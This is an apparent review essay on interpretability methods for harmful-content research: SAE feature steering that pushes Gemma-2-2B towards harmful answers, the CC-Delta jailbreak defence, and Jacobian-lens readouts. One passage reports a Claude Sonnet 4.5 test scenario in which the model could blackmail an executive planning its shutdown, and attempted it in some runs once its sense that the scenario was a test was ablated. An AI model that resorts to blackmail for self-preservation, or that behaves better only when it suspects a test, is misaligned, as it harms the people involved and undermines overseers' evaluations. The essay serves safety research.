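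Even with the full matrix, Ward clustering is a strange way to look for features that activate together, because it measures the distance between profiles, which depends on activation strength as much as pattern. Features with the profiles (2, 2, 2) and (20, 20, 20) are active on exactly the same tokens, but their squared distance is 972. The profiles (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) never overlap, but their squared distance is only 2, so Ward clustering would merge them before the first pair.

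*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) groups features on broader evidence. It counts how often features are active together across a whole dataset and adjusts for how common each feature is. Without that adjustment, a feature that is active nearly everywhere would seem related to everything. The few aligned tokens of one prompt aren't enough to make this adjustment. Das and colleagues cite *Signal in the Noise* (Gong and colleagues, 2025) as a precedent for clustering features, but that paper clusters them by the similarity of their labels instead of their activations. It also repeats the clustering at four similarity cut-offs to check whether the results hold. A similar check on $K$ and the cap of 50 would have been useful.

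### What the groups contained

Das and colleagues examined a few groups by hand in layer 23, where steering succeeded most often overall. For a self-harm prompt, the cluster rule selected three features with labels about physical appearance, urban development, and betrayal and conflict between characters. Amplifying them raised the harmfulness score from 1 to 5. In the financial crime category, an effective group had labels about weather forecasts, code for the computer graphics standard OpenGL, and mathematical symbols for scales and measurements.

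Das and colleagues write that most of these features "show a link to the harmful category", but this is hard to accept. Betrayal, and perhaps physical appearance, could be linked to self-harm in a prompt on that subject. However, none of the three financial-crime labels has an evident link to theft or fraud.

The same SAE has features whose labels seem more relevant. For example, Neuronpedia labels one in layer 23 "instances of strong negative sentiment or rejection". That feature may have been inactive on these prompts, or it may not have met the rules' criteria.

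The odd labels have at least three possible explanations. The labels may be poor, the features may have meanings that the labels leave out, or the rules may select features that happen to be active but are unrelated to harm.

### How far to trust the labels

The labels are weak evidence. Neuronpedia shows the exact wording about scales and measurements as the label for feature 5464 of layer 23. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote that label, and nobody has scored it for accuracy.

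Different models can also give the same feature very different labels. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page shows three labels for one feature of the older Gemma-2B. The label from gpt-4o-mini is about economic agreements or negotiations, while the labels from two larger models are about place names and, more loosely, locations and proper nouns. The passage shown with all three labels is a fragment of a journal citation, which doesn't fit any of them especially well.

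Some odd labels are right, though. A feature one layer earlier, in layer 22, has an almost identical OpenGL label. Neuronpedia shows labels for it from three different models, all about graphics programming.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how common each kind of failure is. They asked three interpretability researchers to sort the 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma-2-9B, a larger model in the same family. The researchers compared each feature's labels with 20 passages, some that activated the feature weakly and some that activated it strongly.

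| Verdict | Share of features, by researcher |
|---|---|
| Labels describe the feature well | 45–51% |
| Feature has no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| Labels miss a pattern in topic or tone | 1–4% |
| Labels miss a pattern in spelling or form | 0.4–7% |

These shares are rough because each researcher sorted only about a hundred features by hand, and the classifier that extended those judgements to the rest agreed much less with a reference set. But all three found that most failures came from features without a coherent pattern. Rewriting the labels of these features won't help, since there isn't much to describe. If half of all labels are good and the failures are independent, only one in eight groups of three features has three good labels.

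The table also gives evidence about hidden meanings. If the OpenGL feature also responded to fraud, its label would be missing a pattern in topic. The researchers in Kim and colleagues' study put few features in that category, so hidden meanings are unlikely to be the usual explanation, though a feature with two unrelated meanings might well have looked incoherent to them.

Automatic scores don't solve the problem. They usually measure how well another model can use a feature's label to predict where the feature is active. When Kim and colleagues relied on score thresholds alone, 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set counted as well explained. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) presents eight features that have label scores above 0.9 but never activate on new text written to match their labels, although the way the new passages begin may account for three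 of the eight. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a more basic problem. SAEs get similar scores on trained models and on models with random weights, which have learned nothing, so a high score isn't evidence that a feature corresponds to something the model learned.

A label can also be accurate without identifying a single feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features labelled by human experts and found that 82% shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Nearly all the most common labels concern grammar, so features for varied topics may share labels less often. Still, Das and colleagues report labels but not numbers for their layer-23 features, so it is unclear whether feature 5464 is the one they amplified.

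A feature might also not reappear if the SAE were trained again from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares features that reappear after retraining with features that don't. The unstable ones have lower label scores and more often track fragments of words. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of their labels, against 11% for stable features. The layer-23 labels are about topics, which is weak evidence that those features are stable. There is more reason to doubt the OpenGL-labelled feature in layer 22, because the tokens it promotes most are mainly spellings of "gl".

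Poor labels could explain much of the oddness. But the selection rules would probably produce odd groups even if every label were perfect, because no step compares a harmful prompt with a harmless one. A feature is selected if it is strongly active or has a similar profile to one that is. If the cluster rule does look up layer-20 numbers in layer 23, its groups there should look like a nearly arbitrary sample of topics, which would fit the presence of urban development and betrayal.

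One could tell these explanations apart with fairly little work by running the harmful prompts and their benign versions through the SAE and comparing the activations of the selected features.

### Selecting features by contrast

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, build a comparison into the selection itself. Their method, CC-Delta, is a defence against jailbreaks. It needs pairs of prompts, in which a harmful request appears once on its own and once, word for word, inside a longer jailbreak prompt. For each pair $i$, they average the SAE activations $z$ over the tokens of the request and subtract the average over the same tokens inside the jailbreak:

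$$d^{(i)}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^{\text{plain}}-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^{\text{jailbreak}}.$$

A feature that responds only to the word "bomb" has the same activation in both versions, so its difference is zero and it drops out. Such features are the ones a search from harmful words is most likely to pick up by mistake. The remaining differences reflect the effect of the surrounding text. Since tokens attend only to earlier ones, that effect can come only from text placed before the request.

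Assogba and colleagues compute these differences for 2,020 pairs. They discard features that change in more than 95% of pairs, since those probably reflect the format of the jailbreaks. They then use a statistical test to find features whose differences lean consistently to one side of zero, with a correction for testing tens of thousands of features at once. They rank the survivors by

$$R_f=\frac{|\operatorname{median}(d_f)|}{\operatorname{std}(d_f)+\epsilon},$$

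which favours changes that are large relative to their spread ($\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero). To defend the model, they shift the top features back towards their values on the plain requests. This often takes tens or hundreds of features, compared with three in each of Das and colleagues' groups.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CC-Delta raised the safety score from 67.5 to 74.1 out of 100 without lowering any measure of usefulness by more than ten points. A similar shift without an SAE gave no improvement under the same limit. When Assogba and colleagues removed either the token matching or the statistical filter from the selection, the trade-off between safety and usefulness got worse. Removing both made the model safe but nearly useless. Das and colleagues have no comparable evidence that their choice of features matters.

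The labels of CC-Delta's features are still just as strange. The highest-ranked feature on Llama has a label about freedom of speech and assembly, which is at least plausible. Other labels in the top 25 concern musicians, healthy beverages, Java classes and circular shapes, and four features have no recorded activations to label. Assogba and colleagues expected labels to be unreliable and deliberately ignored them when selecting features. When they looked more closely at the musician feature, they found that many of the passages that activate it mention dangerous behaviour or other sensitive topics, which the label had missed.

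Odd labels therefore don't prove that a selection is bad. One reason may be that labels describe features one at a time, whereas steering changes several at once. Assogba and colleagues show that their whole intervention amounts to adding one fixed vector, a weighted sum of the selected features' directions, to the residual stream. Such a sum can point in a new direction. For example, (1, 3) and (1, −3) add up to (2, 0), which points along neither of them. The sum of features labeled as beverages, musicians and Java classes could likewise point in a direction that no label describes.

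The features may also partly respond to position, since a plain request comes near the start of the prompt and a wrapped one comes later. All of the top 25 features are less active inside the jailbreaks, and 19 are inactive there. On the plain requests, those 19 have almost the same average activation, between 10.7 and 11.2, although their labels have nothing in common. This looks more like one shared cause than 19 separate topics. Wrapping the requests in harmless text of similar length would test whether position is the cause.

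Strong activation on a harmful request doesn't determine whether a feature will make the model's answer safer or more harmful. On Llama, CC-Delta's top features are more active on the plain request than inside the jailbreak, and amplifying them makes the model safer. Das and colleagues also amplify features that are active on harmful prompts, and in some cases the output becomes more harmful. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and features differ.

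## Reading internal states as words

Vocabulary readouts list the words that an internal vector makes the model more likely to write, while the label of an SAE feature describes the text that activates the feature. The readouts require neither an SAE nor a labelling model. The Jacobian lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in every layer, so a researcher interested in "theft" can look up a direction for it, whereas Das and colleagues had to generate one with a separate network.

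### The logit lens

The simplest readout is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It treats a vector from an earlier layer as if it came from the last one:

$$\mathrm{logitlens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's final matrix, with one row per token. The model rescales the vector (norm) just before applying $W_U$, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Reading internal states this way works fairly well near the end of the model, where the remaining blocks add little to the residual stream.

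The logit lens works badly in earlier layers because a model doesn't have to store a concept there in the direction that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ uses to score the matching word. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and $W_U$ scores "theft" by the first and "holiday" by the second. An early layer might represent theft as $(0,1)$, which later layers turn into $(2,\,0.5)$. The model ends up favouring "theft", but the logit lens at the early layer gives "theft" a score of 0 and "holiday" a score of 1.

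*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. On one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of "Mars". The logit lens shows both words in the upper layers, but below 58% of the model's depth it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

An older remedy, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. On the same prompt, its top word is "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, and "Mars" never ranks first. A map trained this way can use anything in the vector that correlates with the answer, so it is better at predicting the output than at describing what the layer contains.

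### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens by measuring what the later layers do to a vector. Imagine adding a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final vector at the same position, or at any later position $t'$, then changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_{L,t'}\approx\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta .$$

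The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$th number of the final vector per unit of change in the $j$th number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, then put the average where the logit lens has nothing:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

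In the two-number example, a suitable matrix is $J=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$. It turns $(0,1)$ into $(2,\,0.5)$, so "theft" now gets the higher score.

The same matrix gives each word a direction. If $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for word $w$, then, leaving out the rescaling, the word's score is

$$u_w\cdot(J_\ell h_\ell)=(J_\ell^{\top}u_w)\cdot h_\ell ,$$

so $v_w=J_\ell^{\top}u_w$ is the direction for $w$ at layer $\ell$. In the example it is $(1,2)$ for "theft" and $(0,\,0.5)$ for "holiday". *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) calls $v_w$ a "writing vector", because adding it raises the output score of $w$ more than adding any other vector of the same length would, at least on average and for small changes. J-Anchor converts its word lists in this way.

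Averaging over many passages separates what a vector makes the model likely to write in general from what it does in one particular text. For example, after the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a nudge towards "spider" mainly makes "8" more likely, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would associate the spider direction with "8". Few other passages ask about legs, and across many passages the nudge more consistently makes the model more likely to mention spiders at some point.

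The Jacobian for prompt $p$ is $J_\ell+E_p$, where $E_p$ is the part specific to that prompt. If the prompts are independent, averaging over $n$ of them shrinks this part by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, which leaves roughly 3% of it at $n=1{,}000$. Gurnee and colleagues found that just ten prompts were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses at finding intermediate concepts, and that more prompts brought modest gains.

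The average doesn't isolate a pure "theft" direction, though. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) breaks $J_\ell$ into response channels. Each channel has an input direction $a_i$, an output direction $b_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$, which gives

$$v_w=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(b_i\cdot u_w)\,a_i .$$

Each word's direction is therefore a mixture of channels, weighted by how strongly each channel responds and how well its output matches the word. Two words that share a strong channel could have similar directions even if their meanings have little in common. The same problem arose when counting harm directions as separate tests.

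The passages have only 128 tokens, so the lens cannot capture effects further ahead than that. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the readout decomposes into predictions of a few concepts over a short horizon. A word that first appears several paragraphs into a harmful answer may therefore contribute little to the readout at the prompt.

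### Swapping one word for another

A readout is only an observation, even though derivatives go into it. To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one word for another inside it. They measure how much of the vector $h$ lies along the directions for a source word and a target word, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the vector alone:

$$\tilde h=h+V(\mathrm{swap}(c)-c),\qquad V=[\,v_{\text{source}}\;\;v_{\text{target}}\,],\quad c=V^{+}h ,$$

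where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the two amounts even when the directions overlap. On the spider prompt, swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt or the output.

On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect earlier than swapping "8" for "6", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to compute the animal first and use it to find the number. If the spider direction already contained a bit of "8" and the swap were changing the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

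The results are weaker when the same swap has to work across many different questions. Exchanging one country, month, animal or number for another gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap, such as small numbers.

In the experiment most relevant to harmful text, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages that never name their language, then swapped the direction for that language with another. With "Spanish" swapped for "French", the model answered that a Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks.

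A readable word can thus control one response and have no visible effect on another. Suppose "burglary" tops the readout while a jailbroken model explains how to enter the neighbour's house. The word may be shaping the explanation, as "Spanish" shaped the choice of author, or it may merely be present, as "Spanish" was during the continuation. The readout would look the same in both cases. The language test used only eight passages, but one clear exception is enough to show that a model does not always use the words that can be read from its internal states.

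The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it was using their length, but the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the model was asked directly for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readouts at twenty positions. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might miss a harmful behaviour in the same way if training had made the behaviour sufficiently automatic.

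They also tested Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The readouts included "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When they ablated the directions for about thirty such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

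This is evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but they could do so in two ways. Ablating them may have stopped the model from representing the scenario as fake. Or it may have mainly kept the model from writing words like "fake", so that the rest of its reasoning followed from a text in which the possibility never came up. Banning the same words from the output, without changing the internal vectors, would show how much the second explanation contributes. The spider questions avoid this problem because their answers are a single token long.

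### Early layers and words of several tokens

The Jacobian lens returns mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Barez and colleagues put its informative range in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the depth. If the same proportions held for Gemma-2-2B, which is uncertain, the range would run from about layer 10 to layer 24. Das and colleagues select their tokens at layer 20, well inside that range, but they also read features in the first ten layers.

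The readout may be noisy in early layers because they contain nothing the model could put into words, or because one averaged matrix cannot translate the form in which they hold such content. In the last few layers, the readout shows little besides the next token. Even in the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found lists of words they couldn't make sense of.

The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens also varies. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examines Minerva-7B for words that are readable internally but that the model suppresses in its answer. In the most informative layers, the Jacobian lens found such words on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The paper recommends the Jacobian lens mainly for reading and expresses more doubt about using it for interventions.

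A bigger restriction is that only single tokens have directions. "Blackmail" is two tokens in Sonnet's vocabulary, so it shows up as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* uses the direction for the first token of any longer name, such as "metric" for "metric space", and reports these concepts separately. This shortcut is risky for harmful concepts, because the direction for "black" presumably has more to do with colour than with extortion.

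Gurnee and colleagues propose a "template lens" for longer words. They have Claude write short passages that lead up to a word without using it, run the model on them, and average its vectors at the final position. The direction for word $w$ is

$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average for that word and $\mu$ the average over all words. The inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ reduces the influence of directions in which the vectors vary a lot anyway, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse stable. They built about 12,700 of these directions.

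The template lens finds "blackmail" as a whole word. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changes the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the first tokens of their names does not. On a test with 126 prompts, the ordinary Jacobian lens got much worse as the hidden concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens did about equally well throughout.

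Like the tuned lens, the method sometimes shows the answer too early. It also ranks a few words near the top on transcripts where they are irrelevant. It uses averages over texts instead of derivatives, so it is closer to the usual way of computing a concept direction than its name suggests.

Two additional models, trained to produce whole phrases, together form an "oracle lens". Before Haiku 4.5 had begun its reply in a conversation about an overdose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), the lens produced a phrase about the dose being toxic and dangerous. A list of single words couldn't have distinguished this from a general association between medicine and danger, because a list doesn't show how its words are related. For example, "kill", "person" and "illegal" could describe a plan to commit murder or a decision to refuse to help with one.

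### JADR: safety words before the answer

Prosvirnin and colleagues use the Jacobian lens to measure how well a model distinguishes dangerous prompts from harmless ones before it starts to answer. Their protocol, JADR, takes the top 100 words at the last position of the prompt in every layer and counts how many belong to each of the six word groups described earlier. Adding up the counts across layers gives one total per prompt, $T(p)$.

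The dangerous prompts are 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. The 320 harmless prompts come from XSTest, which includes the question about killing a Python process, and OKTest, a similar collection. The harmless prompts deliberately use alarming words, so that a measure that only detected violent words in the prompt would do badly on them.

The main score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a random dangerous prompt has more safety words in its readouts than a random harmless one:

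$$\mathrm{SafetyAUC}=P\big[T(p_{\text{dangerous}})>T(p_{\text{harmless}})\big].$$

If two dangerous prompts have totals of 9 and 5 and two harmless ones have 6 and 1, the dangerous prompt has the higher total in three of the four dangerous-harmless pairs, so the score is 0.75. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

Prosvirnin and colleagues test six models with weights stored in 16, 8 and 4 bits. Using fewer bits saves memory but makes the weights less exact. They then generate answers separately and score each one from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT's grader, counting an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.5. The table gives their results at 16 and 4 bits. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, and the "uncensored" version has had its refusal direction removed.

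| Model | SafetyAUC, 16-bit | SafetyAUC, 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit | Harmful answers, 4-bit | Refusals, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-SafeRL-4B | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% | 38.3% |
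| Qwen3-Uncensored-4B | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 0% |

Most of the models separate the two kinds of prompt very well, even though words for harm don't fill the readouts. For a dangerous prompt, Qwen3-4B's lists contain an average of 442 words from the safety group and fewer than three from the harm group, out of 3,500. In three of the six models, the number of harm words either distinguishes dangerous prompts no better than chance or points in the wrong direction. At the point where the answer begins, the available words mostly concern judging or declining the request.

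That makes it hard to tell what SafetyAUC measures. Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret it as recognition of danger, but their safety group mixes words for judging a request with words for refusing it. A model that is about to refuse will represent refusal words whether or not it also represents danger. The sum also gives full weight to the last few layers, where the lens mostly shows the text the model is about to produce.

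Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude from the uncensored model's score of 0.593 that its safety is broken "at the level of representation". But removing the refusal direction should also remove refusal words from the readouts, even if the model still represents a request as dangerous. SafeRL, which scores 0.976 with a refusal rate of zero, is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because its replies call the request illegal without matching the refusal pattern, and "illegal" is on the safety list. Both scores are what one would expect if the measure tracked the model's next few words.

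Scoring words of judgement and words of refusal separately, and leaving out the final layers, would help to settle this. It should be easy to do, because the protocol saves the top 200 words for every prompt and layer.

Even a perfect measure of how well a model recognises dangerous prompts wouldn't be enough to predict its behaviour. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B have nearly identical scores, but Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to about 21 of the 313 dangerous prompts and Gemma to about 7. Gemma also refused 14.7% of the harmless prompts, against 4.1% for Qwen3-8B. The two models seem to differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones. The gap between recognition and behaviour is wider in Qwen3-1.7B, which has a fairly high score but gave harmful answers to a fifth of the dangerous prompts.

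SafeRL would be the most striking case if its harmful answers were real. Prosvirnin and colleagues explain the 34.5% in two incompatible ways. They write in their discussion that the grader mistakes long, safe alternatives for harmful instructions, but conclude that the model recognises danger and discloses harmful information anyway. Someone would have to read the answers to find out which explanation is right.

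Lower precision had smaller effects than the paper's emphasis on it might suggest. At 8 bits, no SafetyAUC changed by more than 0.011. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell by 0.041 and the uncensored model's rose by 0.086. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding the weights partly undoes the edit that removed refusal, and they write that it restores safety words and refusals. Their results don't quite support this. The refusal rate stayed at zero, and the average number of safety words on dangerous prompts fell from 18.5 to 15.2. The uncensored model's score rose because that number fell further on harmless prompts, from 19.1 to 13.5.

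They also compute a score for compliance words and combine the two into a "safety headroom":

$$\mathrm{SH}=\mathrm{SafetyAUC}-(\mathrm{ComplAUC}-0.5).$$

At 4 bits, the headroom fell by 0.088 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.052 for Qwen3-4B and 0.044 for Qwen3-8B, mostly because compliance words became relatively more common on dangerous prompts. Prosvirnin and colleagues present such a fall as an early warning and recommend holding back a model that shows one. But none of the six models gave harmful answers more often at 4 bits than at 16. The warning may still be valid for attacks they didn't try, but the paper reports no case where it proved correct.

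### DangerLens: dangerous words behind a refusal

JADR compares models that mostly behave differently. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ask whether models that refuse equally well can still differ internally. They train two versions of each of three sizes of Qwen1.5, an older family of open models. One version receives safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learns to give harmful answers to the same 1,000 prompts, then receives the same safety training. Afterwards, both versions comply with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark.

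The readout covers 800 harmful prompts, 100 for each of eight kinds of hazard. Yang, Yan and colleagues have each model answer the prompts and apply a Jacobian lens at the answer's first token and at points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. They keep the top 20 words in each layer. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judges whether each word is a concrete harmful concept relevant to the prompt. In a separate pass, it assigns the word a role, such as a harmful goal, a means of achieving it, recognition of the hazard, or a safety measure. Its input includes the prompt, the kind of hazard and the word, but not which model the word came from. The final count includes only words labeled as goals or means.

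At the 4B size, the models with a harmful past had an average of 0.106 more such words per list of 20, in layers between 45% and 90% of the model's depth. Averaging the published figures for the eight hazards gives a difference of about 0.07 at the other two sizes.

These differences are small. A gap of 0.106 means one extra dangerous word in every nine or ten lists, or about one in 190 words. The 4B model yields 72 lists per prompt (18 layers at four positions), so the gap adds up to seven or eight words out of 1,440. It is visible only in averages over many prompts, so nobody could identify a model's history from a single list. The largest difference at any one layer of the 4B model was 0.255, or one extra word in four lists. At the 7B size, the difference was reversed for some hazards, including cyber abuse.

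The human check supports part of the measurement. Annotators confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms that the judge had rated as concretely harmful, so the judge rarely labels an innocent word as dangerous in such clear cases. The figure doesn't show how many dangerous words the judge missed. The annotators also didn't check the roles, which determine whether a word is counted. "Phishing" is counted as a means of deception if the judge assigns it that role, but a model that recognizes a phishing request and refuses it could also represent the word. The readout doesn't distinguish the two uses, so the judge has to infer the role from the prompt.

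Yang, Yan and colleagues repeat the measurement with several changes, using one of their three training runs at each size. The numbers below are the additional dangerous words per list in the models with a harmful past.

| Readout | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Jacobian lens for each model, top 20 | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Logit lens, top 20 | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| One lens from the original model, top 20 | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
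| Separate Jacobian lens for each model, top 10 | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0.057 |

Three lenses fitted to different texts gave gaps between 0.117 and 0.123 at 4B, so the choice of fitting text hardly matters. But applying the original model's lens to both versions more than doubles the gap at 4B, and the logit lens shows no clear gap at 0.5B. The direction of the effect is fairly robust, but its size depends partly on the lens. The run used for these comparisons also had a larger gap than the three-run average at every size.

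A model's readouts also depend on the text it has already generated. If one version tends to write "I can't help with phishing" and the other "I can't help with that", their later readouts will differ for reasons that have little to do with hidden knowledge. Running both versions on an identical refusal would remove this difference.

The training history did affect later behaviour. After both 4B versions were trained on 200 new harmful examples, the one with earlier harmful training complied with 44.8% of HarmBench requests, and the other with 32.9%. By 800 examples the rates were nearly equal. Yang, Yan and colleagues describe a regression, using separate prompts, that could test whether the word counts predict this vulnerability, but they don't report its result.

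In the six cases shown, a word in the readout behind a refusal, such as "credentials" or "phishing", appears in the model's harmful answer to the same prompt after those 200 examples. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because the selection required the word to appear in the later answer. "Credentials" was in only one of the 72 lists for its prompt. A word closely related to a request is also likely to appear in any detailed answer to it, whether or not the earlier representation helped produce that answer.

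An experimenter could test the connection with an ablation. Once the retrained model complies with a request, the experimenter could remove the directions for the dangerous words found earlier, except those for words the model is about to write, and compare the result with removing the directions for the same number of unrelated words. If the harmful answers continued in both cases, the model could evidently produce them without the removed dangerous-word directions.

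## What amplifying the features shows

To find out whether their feature groups affect what the model writes, Das and colleagues amplify them. For each prompt, they increase the activations of a group's three features in one layer while Gemma-2-2B generates a response, and they repeat this across the layers and the three grouping rules. Grok scores every response from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), depending on whether it complies with the request and how much detail it gives. If $r(x)$ is the score of the unsteered response to prompt $x$, and $r^*(x,\ell)$ the score after steering in layer $\ell$, they call the layer vulnerable for that prompt when

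$$r^*(x,\ell) > r(x).$$

Testing 265 prompts at 26 layers with three rules would give 20,670 tests. The paper reports about half that many, presumably because the rules don't always find a usable group. The score rose in 1,798 of 10,306 tests (17.4%), compared with 618 of 10,307 (6.0%) when the same features were amplified on harmless rewrites of the prompts. Of the responses that scored 1 without steering, 3.7% rose to 5 with steering and 1.1% rose to 4. The paper presents this combined 4.8% as its strongest evidence that the groups are sufficient to cause harmful output.

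### Where the scores rose

Most of the score increases occur in layers 14 to 25, roughly the upper half of the model. Increases in these layers appear in several categories of harm, most consistently in violence and non-violent unethical behaviour. The cluster rule, which uses all the aligned tokens, works reliably from about layer 13 onwards. The single-token rule does about as well and also works in some early layers, with a sharp peak at layer 7 for non-violent unethical behaviour. The linkage rule raises scores on fewer prompts, and its increases are slightly concentrated in the last two layers.

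Das and colleagues attribute this pattern to early layers representing mostly words and grammar, and later layers representing meanings relevant to the task. That may be right for the middle of the model, but it doesn't explain why amplification succeeds at layer 25, the last layer. Only a rescaling and the matrix that scores the vocabulary come after it. Amplifying a feature there favours roughly the same tokens at every step, and it affects the rest of the response only because the tokens already generated are fed back into the model. A harmful answer produced this way is therefore weak evidence about how the model processes a harmful request.

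The paper also compares the method with a baseline, an automated attack that alters the prompts to disturb features in layer 16. The baseline produced 26 responses with a score of 5, against 17 for feature steering. Das and colleagues warn that the two numbers have different denominators, because the baseline covers all 265 prompts, while the steering count covers only prompts for which a rule found a valid group. They don't give the size of that smaller set, so a reader can't turn the 17 into a rate.

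The count of 17 is also generous because it uses the best of the three rules for each category. The clearest advantage over the baseline is in violence, with five top scores against two. The cluster and single-token rules both kept all 20 prompts in that category, so both counts are out of 20. But if the two methods were equally effective, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time. Financial crime has no top scores, so the feature group with the OpenGL label, which the paper describes as highly effective, apparently never raised a response's score to 5.

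It is also unclear whether the 17 refers to responses or prompts. If it refers to responses, the three rules together produced at most 51 scores of 5. Since 3.7% of the tests that began at 1 ended at 5, at most about 1,380 of the 10,306 tests can have begun at 1. Grok would then have rated the unsteered response above 1 in nearly nine tests out of ten, so steering would have had few safe responses to make harmful. If the 17 refers to prompts, each prompt had many chances to reach 5 under feature steering but only one under the baseline.

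### Counting only the rises

The definition of a vulnerable layer counts every rise in the score but no falls. A language model's output is usually partly random, and a judge may score the same response differently a second time. Some scores would therefore rise even if steering had no effect.

Suppose steering has no effect and every response scores either 1 or 3. If the chance of a 3 is $p$, the probability that the unsteered response scores 1 and the steered one scores 3 is $(1-p)\,p$, and a fall from 3 to 1 is equally likely.

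| Prompts | Chance of a 3 | Score rises | Score falls | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 22.5% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 65.1% |
| Harmless | 6.4% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 88.0% |

With these values of $p$, an intervention with no effect reproduces both of the paper's headline rates. It also reproduces the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, which comes entirely from how the model responds without steering. Counting falls would distinguish this case from a real effect, but Das and colleagues report only rises. Running each prompt several times at zero steering strength would also work, since any rise would be noise.

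The assumed noise is large but not unrealistic. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the same comparison. The overall score changed by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Someone who counted only the 56 would report an improvement on about 11% of prompts, although neither the answers nor the instructions had changed.

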